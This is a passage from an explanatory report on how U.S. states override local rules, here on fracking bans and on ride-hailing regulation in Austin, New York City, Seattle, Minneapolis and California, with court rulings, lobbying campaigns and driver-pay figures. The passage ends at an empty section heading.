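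The split mattered because an opinion joined by only three of six justices doesn't bind later courts. The split left open whether the amendment limited the legislature or whether Act 13 had just gone too far. In 2017 a majority of the court adopted Castille's approach to the amendment in a case about gas royalties from state forests, which gave the environmental ground much stronger legal support.

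Pennsylvania towns can therefore still decide where drilling may happen, while the state largely controls how companies drill. A complete ban would be hard to defend, because the state's courts generally require each municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere. The amendment doesn't require towns to set strict limits. In 2018 a state appeals court let Allegheny Township, near Pittsburgh, allow gas wells in all its zoning districts.

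### New York's reading of "regulation"

New York's towns won without such a constitutional provision, and under a statute that looked worse for them than Colorado's. The state's oil and gas law expressly superseded local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries", with exceptions only for local roads and property taxes. In 2011 Dryden, a town near Ithaca, nevertheless amended its zoning to ban all gas exploration and production, and Middlefield, near Cooperstown, adopted a similar ban. A gas company with leases in Dryden sued that town, and a dairy farm that had leased its land for drilling sued Middlefield.

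The challengers argued that a ban is the most extreme way to regulate an industry, and that legislators who listed two exceptions to state preemption could have listed zoning too. In June 2014 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected that argument by five votes to two in *Wallach v. Town of Dryden*. The majority read "regulation" to mean rules on how companies drill and run their wells, whereas zoning governs how people may use land and affects an industry only as a consequence. The court had drawn the same line in 1987 for gravel mines. The majority also noted that the legislature had explicitly overridden local zoning in other statutes, such as the one on hazardous waste sites, so it knew how to do so. The dissenters thought the towns had regulated the gas industry and merely called it zoning.

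New York's towns kept their fracking bans despite an express override in state law, while Colorado's cities lost theirs without one. This was mainly because the courts began from different presumptions. New York's judges wanted a clear statement from the legislature before they would take away a town's control over land use. Colorado's judges asked whether a ban interfered with the state's goals, and a total ban on a standard production method almost always will. A company relying on an old state statute would have a much harder time in a state that follows New York's approach.

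New York's legislature could have responded to *Dryden* with a clearer statute, as Texas did to Denton, but it had little reason to. The state had withheld permits for large-scale fracking since 2008 while it studied the risks, and in December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban. The ban became formal in 2015, and legislators wrote it into statute in 2020. *Dryden* is therefore good evidence of how a court may read an ambiguous override, but the town bans never had to withstand a state government that wanted drilling. The town bans still have some independent effect, because Dryden's ban covers all gas drilling and the state's covers only certain kinds of fracking.

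### California answers its supreme court

In November 2016, about 56 percent of voters in Monterey County, California, approved Measure Z, which banned fracking and new oil and gas wells and phased out the underground injection and surface storage of oilfield wastewater. The fracking ban mattered least in practice, because companies use steam to extract the heavy oil in the county's main field. Chevron, other companies and mineral owners sued. The trial judge left the fracking ban standing because the plaintiffs weren't fracking in the county, but held that state law preempted the limits on wells and wastewater.

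In *Chevron U.S.A. v. County of Monterey*, the California Supreme Court ruled unanimously in August 2023 that Monterey County's Measure Z conflicted with state law. A state statute directs the official who supervises oil wells to let operators use "all methods and practices known to the oil industry" that the supervisor finds suitable for recovering more oil. Measure Z banned some of those methods regardless of what the supervisor decided. Its defenders argued that it was an ordinary land-use rule, but the court held that it regulated how companies produce oil, which is for the state to decide. The court did not overturn older decisions that had let California cities keep drilling out of particular areas or ban it.

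The ruling had the odd result that a local government might be able to exclude oil wells from an area, but couldn't allow them while forbidding the production methods it considered most harmful. Legislators responded with AB 3233, by Assemblymember Dawn Addis, whose district includes part of the county. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. It lets cities and counties limit or prohibit oil and gas operations, including the methods companies use and the places where they operate, so the court's distinction between how and where no longer determines what local governments can regulate.

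AB 3233 did not reinstate Measure Z. Longmont's experience suggests that a court might not reopen an old judgment just because the statute behind it had changed, so a new ordinance would be safer for the county. Mineral owners could still claim compensation if a ban made their property worthless, because that right comes from the constitution.

Colorado's and California's courts were interpreting statutes, so legislators there could reverse the results by ordinary majority vote. New York's legislature could have overturned the towns' victory the same way if the state's politics had favored fracking. Pennsylvania's court ruled on constitutional grounds, so a legislature that wanted to restore Act 13's zoning rules would have to persuade the court to change its mind or voters to amend the constitution.

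### Which local tools lasted

Most communities with drilling never tried a ban. Carolyn Loh and Anna Osland surveyed 140 local officials in Colorado, Louisiana, North Dakota and Pennsylvania, four states with a lot of fracking. Fewer than half reported any fracking regulations, and only a handful had imposed moratoria. A quarter of the communities had experienced a fracking accident in the previous five years, usually a spill of hazardous liquids. The American Planning Association's *How DO Planners Deal with Local Fracking?* summarizes the study, which appeared in the association's journal in 2016.

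Loh and Osland found that communities were more likely to have strict rules if they had experienced accidents or if their governments had more knowledge, experience and resources. The least advantaged communities had the least protection. They also found that officials may underestimate the powers they already have. A town can often require fencing and landscaping, restrict industrial uses to certain areas, keep heavy trucks off local roads, or require a special permit for each site. The study relied on officials' own reports, so it is better evidence of what rules local governments adopted than of how those rules fared when companies challenged them.

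A separate review by Tushar Kansal, Patrick Field and Pallavi Phartiyal, also for the American Planning Association, examined what state law allowed local governments to regulate in eight states. Local governments had some authority over roads in seven of the eight, and over well locations and nuisances such as noise in six. Only New Mexico and Texas gave them any authority over technical matters, and the review seems to overstate local authority in Texas after HB 40, which reserves everything underground to the state. West Virginia gave local governments no authority in any category.

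Many places rely on conditional permits, which let a company drill only after the local government has reviewed its plans and attached requirements. In Collier Township, Pennsylvania, according to Negro, an applicant must submit its truck routes and estimated truck weights, show that the trucks can make the turns at each intersection, and post a bond for road repairs if the trucks exceed the weight limits. Wells must also be at least 300 feet from the property line and, without consent, at least 1,000 feet from a school or day care center.

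Negro concludes that companies are less likely to challenge restrictions than bans. Longmont fits that pattern, though the state and the industry did sue over its milder rules and gave up only as part of a political bargain. Companies have less reason to sue over rules they can afford to follow, so a modest ordinance may survive even if it would have lost in court or did little to protect residents.

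A determined state legislature can block even modest local rules. A 2015 North Carolina law invalidated local oil and gas rules stricter than the state's, including land-use rules. Negro could hardly imagine an exception, although one county commissioner argued that a moratorium on fracking might qualify because it wasn't strictly a regulation.

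## Austin's ride-hailing rules and the spread of statewide laws

Drillers had to fight Denton's fracking ban because the gas they wanted lay under the city. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, whose phone apps connect passengers with people driving their own cars, can stop serving a city overnight. Both left Austin in May 2016, two days after voters rejected looser rules for their drivers. They returned a year later, when the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules. By then most states had limited what cities could require of ride-hailing companies.

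### Taxi law and private cars

In most states, cities had regulated taxis for decades. Taxi trips are usually short and use city streets, so councils licensed drivers, inspected cars, set fares and often capped the number of cabs. Some states did part of this work themselves. In Pennsylvania, a state commission regulated taxis everywhere except Philadelphia.

Uber started with professional town cars, which city or state rules already covered. The conflict began when Lyft and UberX, Uber's cheaper service, let ordinary people carry paying passengers in their own cars. The companies argued that taxi rules didn't apply to them because they were technology firms that connected riders with independent drivers. Many regulators disagreed and fined the drivers. A federal judge, Edward Chen, thought Uber was no more a technology company than a cab firm that dispatches cars by radio.

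When ride-hailing companies arrived, nobody had written rules with them in mind, but many cities had rules that arguably prohibited what they were doing. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) call the pattern "disruptive regulation", in which the companies successfully disregarded the existing rules and politicians then wrote separate rules for them, while taxis stayed under the old ones.

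*Uber Über Regulation?*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that 77.5 percent of them approved ride-hailing. The fights were mostly about the conditions of approval.

### Austin's fingerprint rule

UberX and Lyft launched illegally in Austin and Houston in the first half of 2014, and both cities legalized them by that fall. Austin's first rules were temporary. While the council worked on permanent ones, Uber campaigned against Ann Kitchen, the council member who chaired the mobility committee. For a while, Uber's app showed riders a "Kitchen" option offering a horse and buggy.

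The council passed its permanent ordinance in December 2015. The ordinance treated ride-hailing companies much like taxi companies and required drivers to pass a fingerprint-based background check. The companies already ran name-based checks, which searched criminal records for the identity an applicant gave them. Fingerprints make it harder to pass under someone else's identity.

City officials called fingerprinting an extra layer of security, while the companies called it burdensome and unnecessary, according to the TV station WTSP. Lyft mainly objected that the rules made it harder for part-time drivers to get started. This is a reasonable concern, since an extra appointment matters more to someone who plans to drive five hours a week than to a full-time cab driver. Fingerprint databases can also contain incomplete arrest records, which may unfairly keep an applicant from getting work.

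Uber and Lyft wrote a replacement ordinance and funded a group, Ridesharing Works for Austin, that collected 65,000 signatures for it in three weeks. The petition forced the council to either adopt the companies' version or put it on the ballot as Proposition 1, where a vote against it was a vote to keep the council's ordinance. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the proposal kept most of the council's rules, and the most contested change was to the fingerprint requirement.

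The companies spent $8.6 million on the campaign, according to *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report for two groups that campaign for workers' rights. The previous record for an Austin city election was the $1.2 million that Steve Adler spent to become mayor in 2014 (The Austin Chronicle, *Money Doesn't Talk, It Swears*, 2016). Proposition 1's opponents spent just over $100,000 but won with about 56 percent of the vote, 48,673 to 38,539 (The Texas Tribune, 2016), which means the companies spent more than $200 for each vote they received.

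The campaign itself may have put some voters off. Laura Morrison, a former council member who spoke for the opposition, blamed an attitude of "my way or the highway". The Independent reported that one resident sued Uber, seeking to represent others too, and accused it of sending illegal automated text messages.

### A year without Uber and Lyft

Uber and Lyft stopped service in Austin on May 9, 2016. A taxi drivers' cooperative and a nonprofit ride-hailing company stepped in. Borkholder and colleagues count 12 ride-hailing companies that entered the market, seven of which were still operating in spring 2017. Ride-hailing companies could evidently operate under Austin's ordinance, though the counts don't measure whether the replacements matched the old prices and waiting times.

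In a San Francisco survey, one third of ride-hailing passengers said they would have taken public transit for their latest trip if the service hadn't existed. Austin has a much thinner transit network, so a smaller share of its riders probably switched to buses. The survey answers are also hypothetical, which makes them weaker evidence than what riders do when a service disappears.

The companies meanwhile took their case to the state legislature. Rep. Chris Paddie, a Republican from the small city of Marshall, sponsored House Bill 100. An official Texas Legislature analysis described local rules as "often arbitrary and onerous" and argued that losing the companies left people with fewer safe ways to travel. Mayor Adler testified against the bill, as did representatives of Dallas, El Paso, Houston, San Antonio and the Texas Municipal League. Uber had 26 lobbyists working in Texas that year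 and spent between $820,000 and $1.6 million on them. (Texas requires lobbyists to disclose only ranges.)

Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on May 29, 2017. According to the San Antonio Report, it took effect immediately, and Uber and Lyft planned to resume service in Austin that day. The new law cancelled the ride-hailing rules of 20 Texas cities and barred new ones, with exceptions for airports and cruise ship terminals.

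HB 100 took more from cities than HB 40, the 2015 fracking law, which left them some aboveground rules. But HB 100 also created a replacement standard, which HB 40 did not. A ride-hailing company now needed a permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation and had to run its own background checks on drivers. Borkholder and colleagues compare this standard with the city rules, using data from the Texas House's research office:

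| Requirement | Austin | Houston | Texas under HB 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company permit | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the state |
| City permit for each driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on driving time | 12 hours in 24 | 12 hours in 24 | No |
| Limit on surge pricing | Yes | No | No |

Houston had also charged companies 2 percent of their gross receipts. In September 2017 the Texas department proposed a $10,500 application fee and a $7,500 annual renewal fee, and expected about ten companies to apply. Cities lost fee income they could have spent on enforcement or rides for people with disabilities.

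### From California and Colorado to most of the country

Texas came fairly late to this kind of law. In 2013 California's Public Utilities Commission created a new legal category, the transportation network company. The commission defined it as a company that uses an online platform to connect passengers with drivers using their own, non-commercial vehicles, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to organized labor. Companies in this category weren't taxi companies, so they could operate under state rules on matters like background checks and insurance instead of city taxi rules.

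In 2014, Colorado's legislature became the first to pass a statewide ride-hailing law. The law gave the state's utilities commission exclusive authority over ride-hailing and barred local governments from regulating the companies or their drivers.

Insurance then gave other legislatures a reason to act. Personal car insurance often doesn't cover a driver who is working for pay, and a city council can't easily fix that, because states regulate insurance. In the spring of 2015 the major insurers and the ride-hailing companies agreed on terms for filling the gap. Some states passed laws that dealt only with insurance. In many others, according to Borkholder and colleagues, the companies seem to have used the insurance agreement to bring in other provisions, including limits on cities.

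The Economic Policy Institute's timeline shows one state limiting local ride-hailing rules in 2014, 16 more in 2015, 14 in 2016 and eight in 2017. By June 2017, 48 states had some kind of ride-hailing law, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Support for the limits crossed party lines, and Democrats held the governorship and the legislature in Colorado, Delaware, Rhode Island and California when those states passed theirs.

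### How many states limit local rules

The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ rights preemption in the U.S.*, a tracker updated in February 2025, lists 44 states that limit local regulation of ride-hailing. It omits Minnesota, which overrode Minneapolis's driver-pay rules in 2024, so 45 is probably a better count. The tracker includes any limit on local power, however small. California's law stops cities from each requiring a business license from the same driver, Maryland's restricts local taxes on rides, and South Dakota's covers only insurance. Without those three states, the tracker's total is 41.

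Excluding California may be a mistake, though. Borkholder and colleagues list it among the states whose ride-hailing statutes don't mention preemption but may limit local authority through other legal theories. The 2013 rules had already put the companies under a state commission.

The remaining laws differ a lot too. New York's exempts New York City, and Pennsylvania's exempts Philadelphia. Kentucky lets cities of more than 20,000 people set standards for drivers. Alabama and Alaska let cities ban ride-hailing but not regulate it, so a council that only wants fingerprint checks would have to threaten to ban a service many residents use. California's oil counties faced a similar all-or-nothing choice after the 2023 ruling on Monterey County's Measure Z.

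Earlier counts used stricter or looser definitions. Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, cited an August 2017 tally of 33 states that explicitly preempted local rules and seven that partly did. In 2018 Gali Racabi, a labor law scholar, counted 42 states with preempting laws and found that these laws usually preserved local rules on airports, traffic and parking. Illinois shows why the counts vary, because its law forbids local rules that are less restrictive than the state's but allows stricter ones. The Economic Policy Institute therefore doesn't count Illinois, while a National Academies survey of state statutes classed it among the states limiting local regulation. Chicago uses its power to set stricter rules by licensing ride-hailing companies and limiting drivers to 10 hours in any 24.

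Whichever count is used, the laws have lasted. The 2025 tracker lists repeals of other state limits, such as Colorado's ban on local minimum wages, but no repeal of a ride-hailing override. Legislatures have made small exceptions. Colorado, for instance, now lets school districts set extra standards when they hire ride-hailing companies to transport students.

### The companies' method

Borkholder and colleagues reconstructed the companies' campaigns from lobbying records, officials' emails and more than 30 interviews and conversations. They chose six states partly because the companies were active there. Their evidence is good on how the campaigns worked but weaker on how typical those campaigns were.

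The companies launched before they negotiated, using free rides and bonuses to attract passengers and drivers quickly. In Philadelphia, the parking authority ordered rides through Uber's app, ticketed the drivers and impounded their cars. Uber promised to pay the drivers' costs and started blocking ride requests from people and internet addresses linked to the agency. Ten months later it had more than 12,000 drivers there and still had no permission to operate. Pennsylvania's state commission sought $11.3 million from Uber for over 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million, or less than $30 per violation.

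Ride-hailing companies could get their riders to lobby for them. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive at the time, believed that people who had tried the service would "demand it and defend its right to exist". In January 2016, Miami-Dade County's commissioners were choosing between a proposal that treated taxis and ride-hailing more equally and one that the companies preferred. Uber emailed every rider in the area a link for writing to their commissioner, with the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade". It copied every message to the commission's chair, who backed the more equal proposal, and he withdrew it.

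Uber and Lyft then threatened to leave cities, and one or both suspended service in Austin, Corpus Christi, Galveston, Houston and Midland. In Galveston, residents asked a council member why the city hadn't allowed Uber to operate, although a smaller competitor was still working under the same ordinance. The threats seem to have been partly bargaining, because Uber stayed in Houston despite a fingerprint requirement, though Lyft left. Supporters of Austin's Proposition 1 replied that the requirement had left Uber in Houston with too few drivers, long waits and high prices, as San Antonio Report noted before the vote.

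After a local fight drew attention to the problem, lobbyists asked the state to solve it. In 2016 Uber had 370 registered lobbyists in 44 states, and Uber and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. Emails from Ohio and Oregon show that Uber wrote or co-wrote the original bills, and in Florida a senator's staff called an early draft "our Uber language".

The companies could also offer legislators a ready-made text. From 2014 the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that circulates draft bills to state legislators, promoted a model ride-hailing act with terms on insurance and background checks and a provision that drivers "need not" be employees. Wen's *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (2024) measured how closely state laws followed the model bill that ride-hailing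 companies promoted. Lobbying influenced the text much more where legislators knew less than the companies did. Legislators copied less when they had the resources to do their own research, when hearings or press coverage brought out other views, and when opponents also lobbied. This helps explain why the companies preferred to deal with state legislators, because city officials had years of experience with taxis, and local taxi firms and disability groups knew how to reach them.

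The method didn't always work. In Oregon, a statewide bill collapsed after The New York Times revealed "Greyball", a tool that Uber used to identify regulators and keep them from getting rides. Portland's audit found that Uber had tagged 16 officials' accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in 16 days. In Washington State, a bill to override local rules also died in 2017.

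Collier and colleagues note that riders and drivers are scattered and have no strong organization of their own, so they depended on the companies, or on the companies' opponents, to press their interests. Uber was a fairly good advocate for riders because they wanted the service to continue. Drivers gained less, and their disputes over pay and employment mostly went to court. Uber organized the flood of messages from riders, but the messages probably reflected a real preference.

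### The case for uniform rules

The companies' main public argument was that a "patchwork" of city rules raised costs and made it harder for drivers and riders to use the service. Borkholder and colleagues find this argument odd because the companies' software could reportedly change prices in each area every few minutes. That reply seems to overlook requirements such as fingerprinting drivers, which software can't do. Twenty Texas cities had adopted their own rules, and a driver in a large metropolitan area might cross several city limits in an evening. One permit that every city had to accept would help that driver a lot.

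Statewide uniformity would not require weak standards. Texas could have required fingerprint checks statewide, or created a single driver's permit while letting cities set limits on hours. Concern about a patchwork of local rules supports a uniform rule on who may drive, but it gives little reason to stop Austin from setting its own policy on surge pricing.

*R Street applauds Texas House passage of H.B. 100* (2017), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argued that local rules had driven companies out of some of the state's largest cities, with sometimes disastrous results. Austin's experience supports the claim about departures better than the claim about disastrous results, because other companies moved in.

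### What the state standards contain

Most state laws require a company to register or obtain a license, often for $5,000 a year or less, but otherwise regulate companies fairly lightly. Borkholder and colleagues reviewed more than 40 of these laws and found that only a dozen protected customers' privacy and about half set a minimum age for drivers. Only a handful limited working hours or surge pricing. Many merely required a company without a wheelchair-accessible car to refer the passenger to one, if one was available.

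The laws often settled whether drivers are employees, which cities mostly couldn't have done. Employees usually have rights to a minimum wage, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries at work, and independent contractors usually don't. Racabi found provisions on drivers' employment status in 32 states' laws, most of them favoring the companies' view. In 2015 Alaska's labor department told Uber that it had to pay workers' compensation costs as an employer, and two years later the legislature declared that drivers weren't employees. Supporters presented the overrides as a way to simplify local licensing, and Borkholder and colleagues could find no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Texas or Florida at which companies or legislators raised drivers' employment status.

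It is much harder to say whether passengers became less safe. Austin required fingerprints until May 2017, when it lost the power to do so, but the companies operating in the city changed at the same time. A change in assaults could therefore reflect the companies, the number of trips or the background checks. Serious assaults are also rare. If they happened once in every million trips, a city with five million trips a year would have about five. Even if fingerprinting cut that to two or three, ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide the difference.

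A convincing comparison would need several years of data on incidents per trip, recorded the same way in cities with and without fingerprint checks. The companies hold most of that data, and cities had trouble getting trip data from them even before the overrides. HB 100 also removed the local differences within Texas that researchers could have compared.

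## How New York City, Seattle and Minneapolis kept or traded their power over ride-hailing

New York City, Seattle and Minneapolis had more bargaining power than Austin, which had little once Uber and Lyft had left and the Texas legislature had taken their side. New York City still decides how many ride-hailing cars may operate and how much their drivers must earn. Seattle and Minneapolis passed minimum pay rates for drivers, which their states then replaced with statewide standards. In California, the companies asked voters to approve a similar trade of local power for statewide standards.

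### New York City keeps control

A 1971 local law created the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, which licenses taxis, other hired cars and their drivers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Uber entered the city in 2011 using cars and drivers that already held the commission's licenses, so ride-hailing there never depended on unlicensed private cars. Because the companies already operated legally in the city, state legislators could easily leave it out when they legalized the service elsewhere in New York in 2017.

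In August 2018 New York's city council stopped new ride-hailing licenses for 12 months and required minimum pay for drivers. Dyson (2018) reported in *New York approves cap on Uber and Lyft numbers* that the city had about 80,000 ride-hailing cars and 13,500 yellow cabs. Taxi drivers protesting outside the commission said that many of the ride-hailing cars were driving around empty, and highlighted the suicides of six of their colleagues.

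That December the commission set the pay floor at $27.86 an hour, or $17.22 after expenses. Its study had found that most drivers earned about $11.90, according to The Verge's *New York commission votes to increase minimum wage for Uber, Lyft drivers* (2018). To cover time that drivers spend waiting or heading to a pickup, the formula divides the pay for a trip's miles and minutes by the share of working time that drivers have a passenger. If the miles and minutes come to $14.50, the trip must pay $25 when drivers have a passenger 58 percent of the time, but about $20.70 when they have one 70 percent of the time.

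That gave the companies a reason to keep idle drivers off the app, and they began locking drivers out during slow periods. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. In June 2025 the commission restricted lockouts and raised pay by 5 percent, after first proposing 6.1 percent. The minimum pay for a 30-minute, 7.5-mile trip became $29.07, 26 percent above the 2019 level, according to the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi (2025). Much of that increase only kept up with inflation.

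The temporary halt on new licenses, which exempts wheelchair-accessible cars, has lasted more than eight years. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* counted 103,618 licensed vehicles, 14 percent fewer than in August 2019. Uber and Lyft still provided 22.1 million trips in December 2025, up 4.9 percent from a year earlier. The average wait in January 2026 was 5.4 minutes, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes since 2018.

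So the cap doesn't seem to have made rides much harder to get, though the commission was judging its own policy and other things changed too. The pandemic reduced the number of cars, and Uber now forwards many requests to yellow cabs, including more than 800,000 in Manhattan in one month. The evidence on pay is more mixed. Drivers' median weekly earnings have stayed between about $1,100 and $1,400 before expenses since 2021, while prices have risen. The cap also favors people who already hold a vehicle license over drivers who want one.

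New York City kept its power over ride-hailing, but courts could still strike down its rules. In 2019 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission ordered companies to cut the share of time their cars spent without passengers in the busiest part of Manhattan from 41 to 31 percent. The Verge (2019) reported that a state judge struck down the rule that December as "arbitrary and capricious".

In January 2026 the New York City Council voted 46 to 5 to override a mayoral veto of a law against removing drivers from the apps without just cause. The law would require companies to prove just cause and usually to give 14 days' notice, except for conduct such as assault (Khafagy, 2026, *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards*). A federal judge blocked the law in July, a week before it was due to take effect. The judge thought the companies would probably show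 that it impaired their contracts in violation of the U.S. Constitution, and that it protected too few drivers to justify the impairment (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice*). Unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift the block.

### Seattle loses in court, then trades with the state

In 2015, Seattle tried to let ride-hailing drivers negotiate their pay by passing the country's first ordinance requiring companies to bargain with a drivers' representative. The companies treated drivers as independent contractors. Federal law protects unions of employees, but an agreement on prices among independent businesses is usually illegal price-fixing under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law.

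States can avoid this problem because federal antitrust law exempts their own regulation of markets. A city gets the exemption only if its state has clearly authorized it to replace competition with regulation. If private parties set the prices, the state must also supervise how they do so.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued, and in May 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Seattle didn't qualify. The court described the arrangement as price-fixing by "private cartels" of drivers, according to Justia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Seattle* (2018). Washington law let the city regulate the fares that passengers paid, but not the fees that drivers paid to the companies, Courthouse News reported. The judges rejected a separate claim that federal labor law preempted the ordinance.

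Washington State, 13 other states and the District of Columbia supported Seattle's request for a rehearing. They argued in their brief (State of Washington, 2018) that states would lose much of their power to delegate if they had to list in advance every way a city might regulate. The court refused to rehear the case that September. The legal blog OnLabor pointed out that the ruling left state governments a way to authorize collective bargaining by drivers.

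In 2020 Seattle instead passed an ordinance setting minimum pay per mile and per minute, effective the following January. Because the city set the rate itself, drivers and companies weren't agreeing on a price, and the antitrust objection largely disappeared.

Both the ride-hailing companies and the drivers' main union, Teamsters Local 117, had reason to want a statewide settlement. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart had put more than $2.6 million into a committee for a possible ballot measure, according to The Markup (2022), and companies had just won such a measure in California. Years of negotiation between the two sides led to House Bill 2076, which Governor Jay Inslee signed in March 2022.

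The union gained several things that Seattle couldn't easily have provided. Perkins Coie's *Washington State's New Rideshare Law* describes Washington as the first state to require minimum pay per trip, paid sick leave and workers' compensation for these drivers. For trips starting in Seattle, companies had to pay at least $1.38 a mile plus 59 cents a minute, with a minimum of $5.17, which roughly preserved the city's existing requirement. Drivers elsewhere got lower rates and a $3 minimum, but most of them had previously had no guaranteed minimum pay. Drivers could also appeal when a company removed them from its app, and the law funded a center to help them with disputes.

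Some of the benefits are smaller than they sound. According to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *New TNC driver rights*, drivers earn an hour of sick leave for every 40 hours of "passenger platform time", which covers only time with a passenger. A driver who has passengers for 24 hours of a 40-hour week earns about 36 minutes of leave.

In exchange, the union accepted that drivers would remain independent contractors under state law. That made it much harder to win full employee rights, and the legislature left unemployment insurance and paid family leave to a study group. Nicole Moore of Rideshare Drivers United, a California group that opposes such deals, argued that the existing arrangement was already "one of employment". The union also could no longer ask Seattle's council for more, because the law barred new local rules on ride-hailing companies. The Association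 of Washington Cities had warned its members about this in *Bill amendments largely preempt cities from regulating TNCs* (2022), while the bill was in committee. The final law kept some existing ordinances in large cities and counties.

### Minneapolis sets a rate that never takes effect

In March 2024 the Minneapolis council required companies to pay drivers at least $1.40 a mile plus 51 cents a minute, or $5 a ride if that was higher. It wanted drivers to earn the equivalent of the city's $15.57 minimum wage after expenses. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, and the council overrode him 10 to 3.

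Uber and Lyft said they would stop service when the Minneapolis ordinance took effect on May 1. They promised to seek a state law against it, Fortune (2024) reported, and later threatened to leave Minnesota altogether. The council postponed the start to July 1. On the last day of its session in May, the legislature set a statewide minimum of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute, starting that December. The law cancelled all local regulation of ride-hailing companies as soon as Governor Tim Walz signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Set for Pay Raise After Minnesota Bill Passes*.

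The council had meanwhile prepared a compromise of its own, at $1.27 a mile and 51 cents a minute. The companies had backed a lower rate from a state study, 89 cents a mile and 49 cents a minute. These are the minimum payments each would require for two trips entirely inside Minneapolis:

| Rate | 10 miles in 20 minutes | 5 miles in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| City ordinance | $24.20 | $17.20 |
| Council's planned compromise | $22.90 | $16.55 |
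| State law | $19.00 | $12.60 |
| Rate the companies backed | $18.70 | $14.25 |

On the 10-mile trip, the driver gets $14.00 for distance and $10.20 for time under the city ordinance, and $12.80 and $6.20 under the state law. The state total is $5.20 lower, a cut of about 21 percent, and only 30 cents more than the driver would get under the rate the companies had supported. On the slower trip, the state rate pays less than the companies' rate because the legislature cut the payment for time much more than the payment for distance. The state minimum beats the companies' rate only on trips that average more than about 28 miles an hour, which is fast for city driving.

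The state law covers more driving, though. The city's rate applied only to the part of a trip inside city limits, which a 10-mile trip would often cross. If half of that trip were in Minneapolis, the ordinance would guarantee $12.10 for that half and nothing for the rest, while the state law would guarantee $19.00 for the whole trip.

Estimates of the raise also differ. The governor's office put it at 20 percent. One council member, quoted in Fox 9's *Minneapolis rideshare ordinance recalled by council after Legislature passes proposal*, put it at 14 percent and said drivers could have had the same rates months earlier under the mayor's plan. Eid Ali, who led the drivers' association that had campaigned for higher pay, called the deal "an amazing victory for drivers", Fortune reported.

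The economics blog Conversable Economist (2024) also preferred the state's outcome, arguing that legislators sympathetic to drivers had been more open to evidence and compromise than the council. Axios (2024) quoted council vice president Aisha Chughtai as saying the deal was possible only because the council had "held firm". Both views can be right. The city's rate might have put drivers out of work if the companies had left, but without it the legislature would have had much less reason to act that spring. Walz had vetoed a bill with higher pay a year earlier.

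Minneapolis lost its pay rate and also the parts of the council's compromise that would have made ride-hailing companies give the city data and show drivers and riders how they set fares. The City of Minneapolis' *Ward 2 updates*, written from a council office, explains that the council dropped those plans because the state had preempted them.

### California voters approve an override

California passed a law in 2019 that presumed workers were employees unless a company met certain tests. Uber, Lyft and delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020. Leathley (2026) reports in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* that the companies spent over $200 million promoting it. The measure made app-based drivers independent contractors if companies met several conditions, and gave the drivers minimum earnings and a health care subsidy.

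Proposition 22 also overrode local power. Its drafters made the same patchwork argument as in Texas, noting that a single trip can pass through several of California's more than 500 cities and counties. The measure stopped local governments from making new rules on subjects such as drivers' pay, licensing, insurance and rights when a company ends their contract. FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code* shows an exception for local rules enacted before October 29, 2019. A ballot measure is also harder to undo than an ordinary statute. Legislators could amend Proposition 22 only by a seven-eighths vote, and only in ways consistent with its purpose.

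Drivers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) challenged Proposition 22 in court. California's constitution gives the legislature power over workers' compensation, and they argued that voters couldn't use an initiative to exclude drivers from it. In July 2024, the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Castellanos v. State of California*, in an opinion by Liu (2024). The court left open whether the legislature could now extend workers' compensation to drivers despite Proposition 22, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024).

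An earlier ruling in the same case probably mattered more to drivers. In 2023 an appeals court upheld most of Proposition 22 but struck down its definition of an amendment, under which a collective bargaining law would have needed a seven-eighths vote. Legislators could therefore pass such a law by an ordinary majority.

California made another trade in 2025. The SEIU sponsored a bill letting drivers unionize, and Uber and Lyft sponsored one cutting the insurance they had to carry for accidents caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers. Required coverage fell from $1 million to $60,000 a person and $300,000 an accident, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom, Pro Tem McGuire, Speaker Rivas announce support for legislation* (2025). Injured passengers, who had no comparable organization in the talks, may pay for part of this deal.

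The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025) provides state authorization and supervision for drivers' bargaining. Seattle's ordinance failed because it lacked both. California legislators declared that the benefits of bargaining outweigh its effect on competition, and they required a state labor board to approve any agreement. The law also creates a single statewide bargaining unit.

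The California Gig Workers Union, which the state certified on September 9, 2026, has limited power over pay. An arbitrator can impose terms on matters such as paid leave and appeals against removal from an app, but can only recommend earnings above Proposition 22's minimums. The companies keep control of pricing and their algorithms, and no agreement can change drivers' status as contractors. The union's organizers planned to survey drivers before bargaining began. Rideshare Drivers United, a rival group, argued in *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) that drivers would need much more than bargaining to win real changes.

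### What drivers and cities got for the trade

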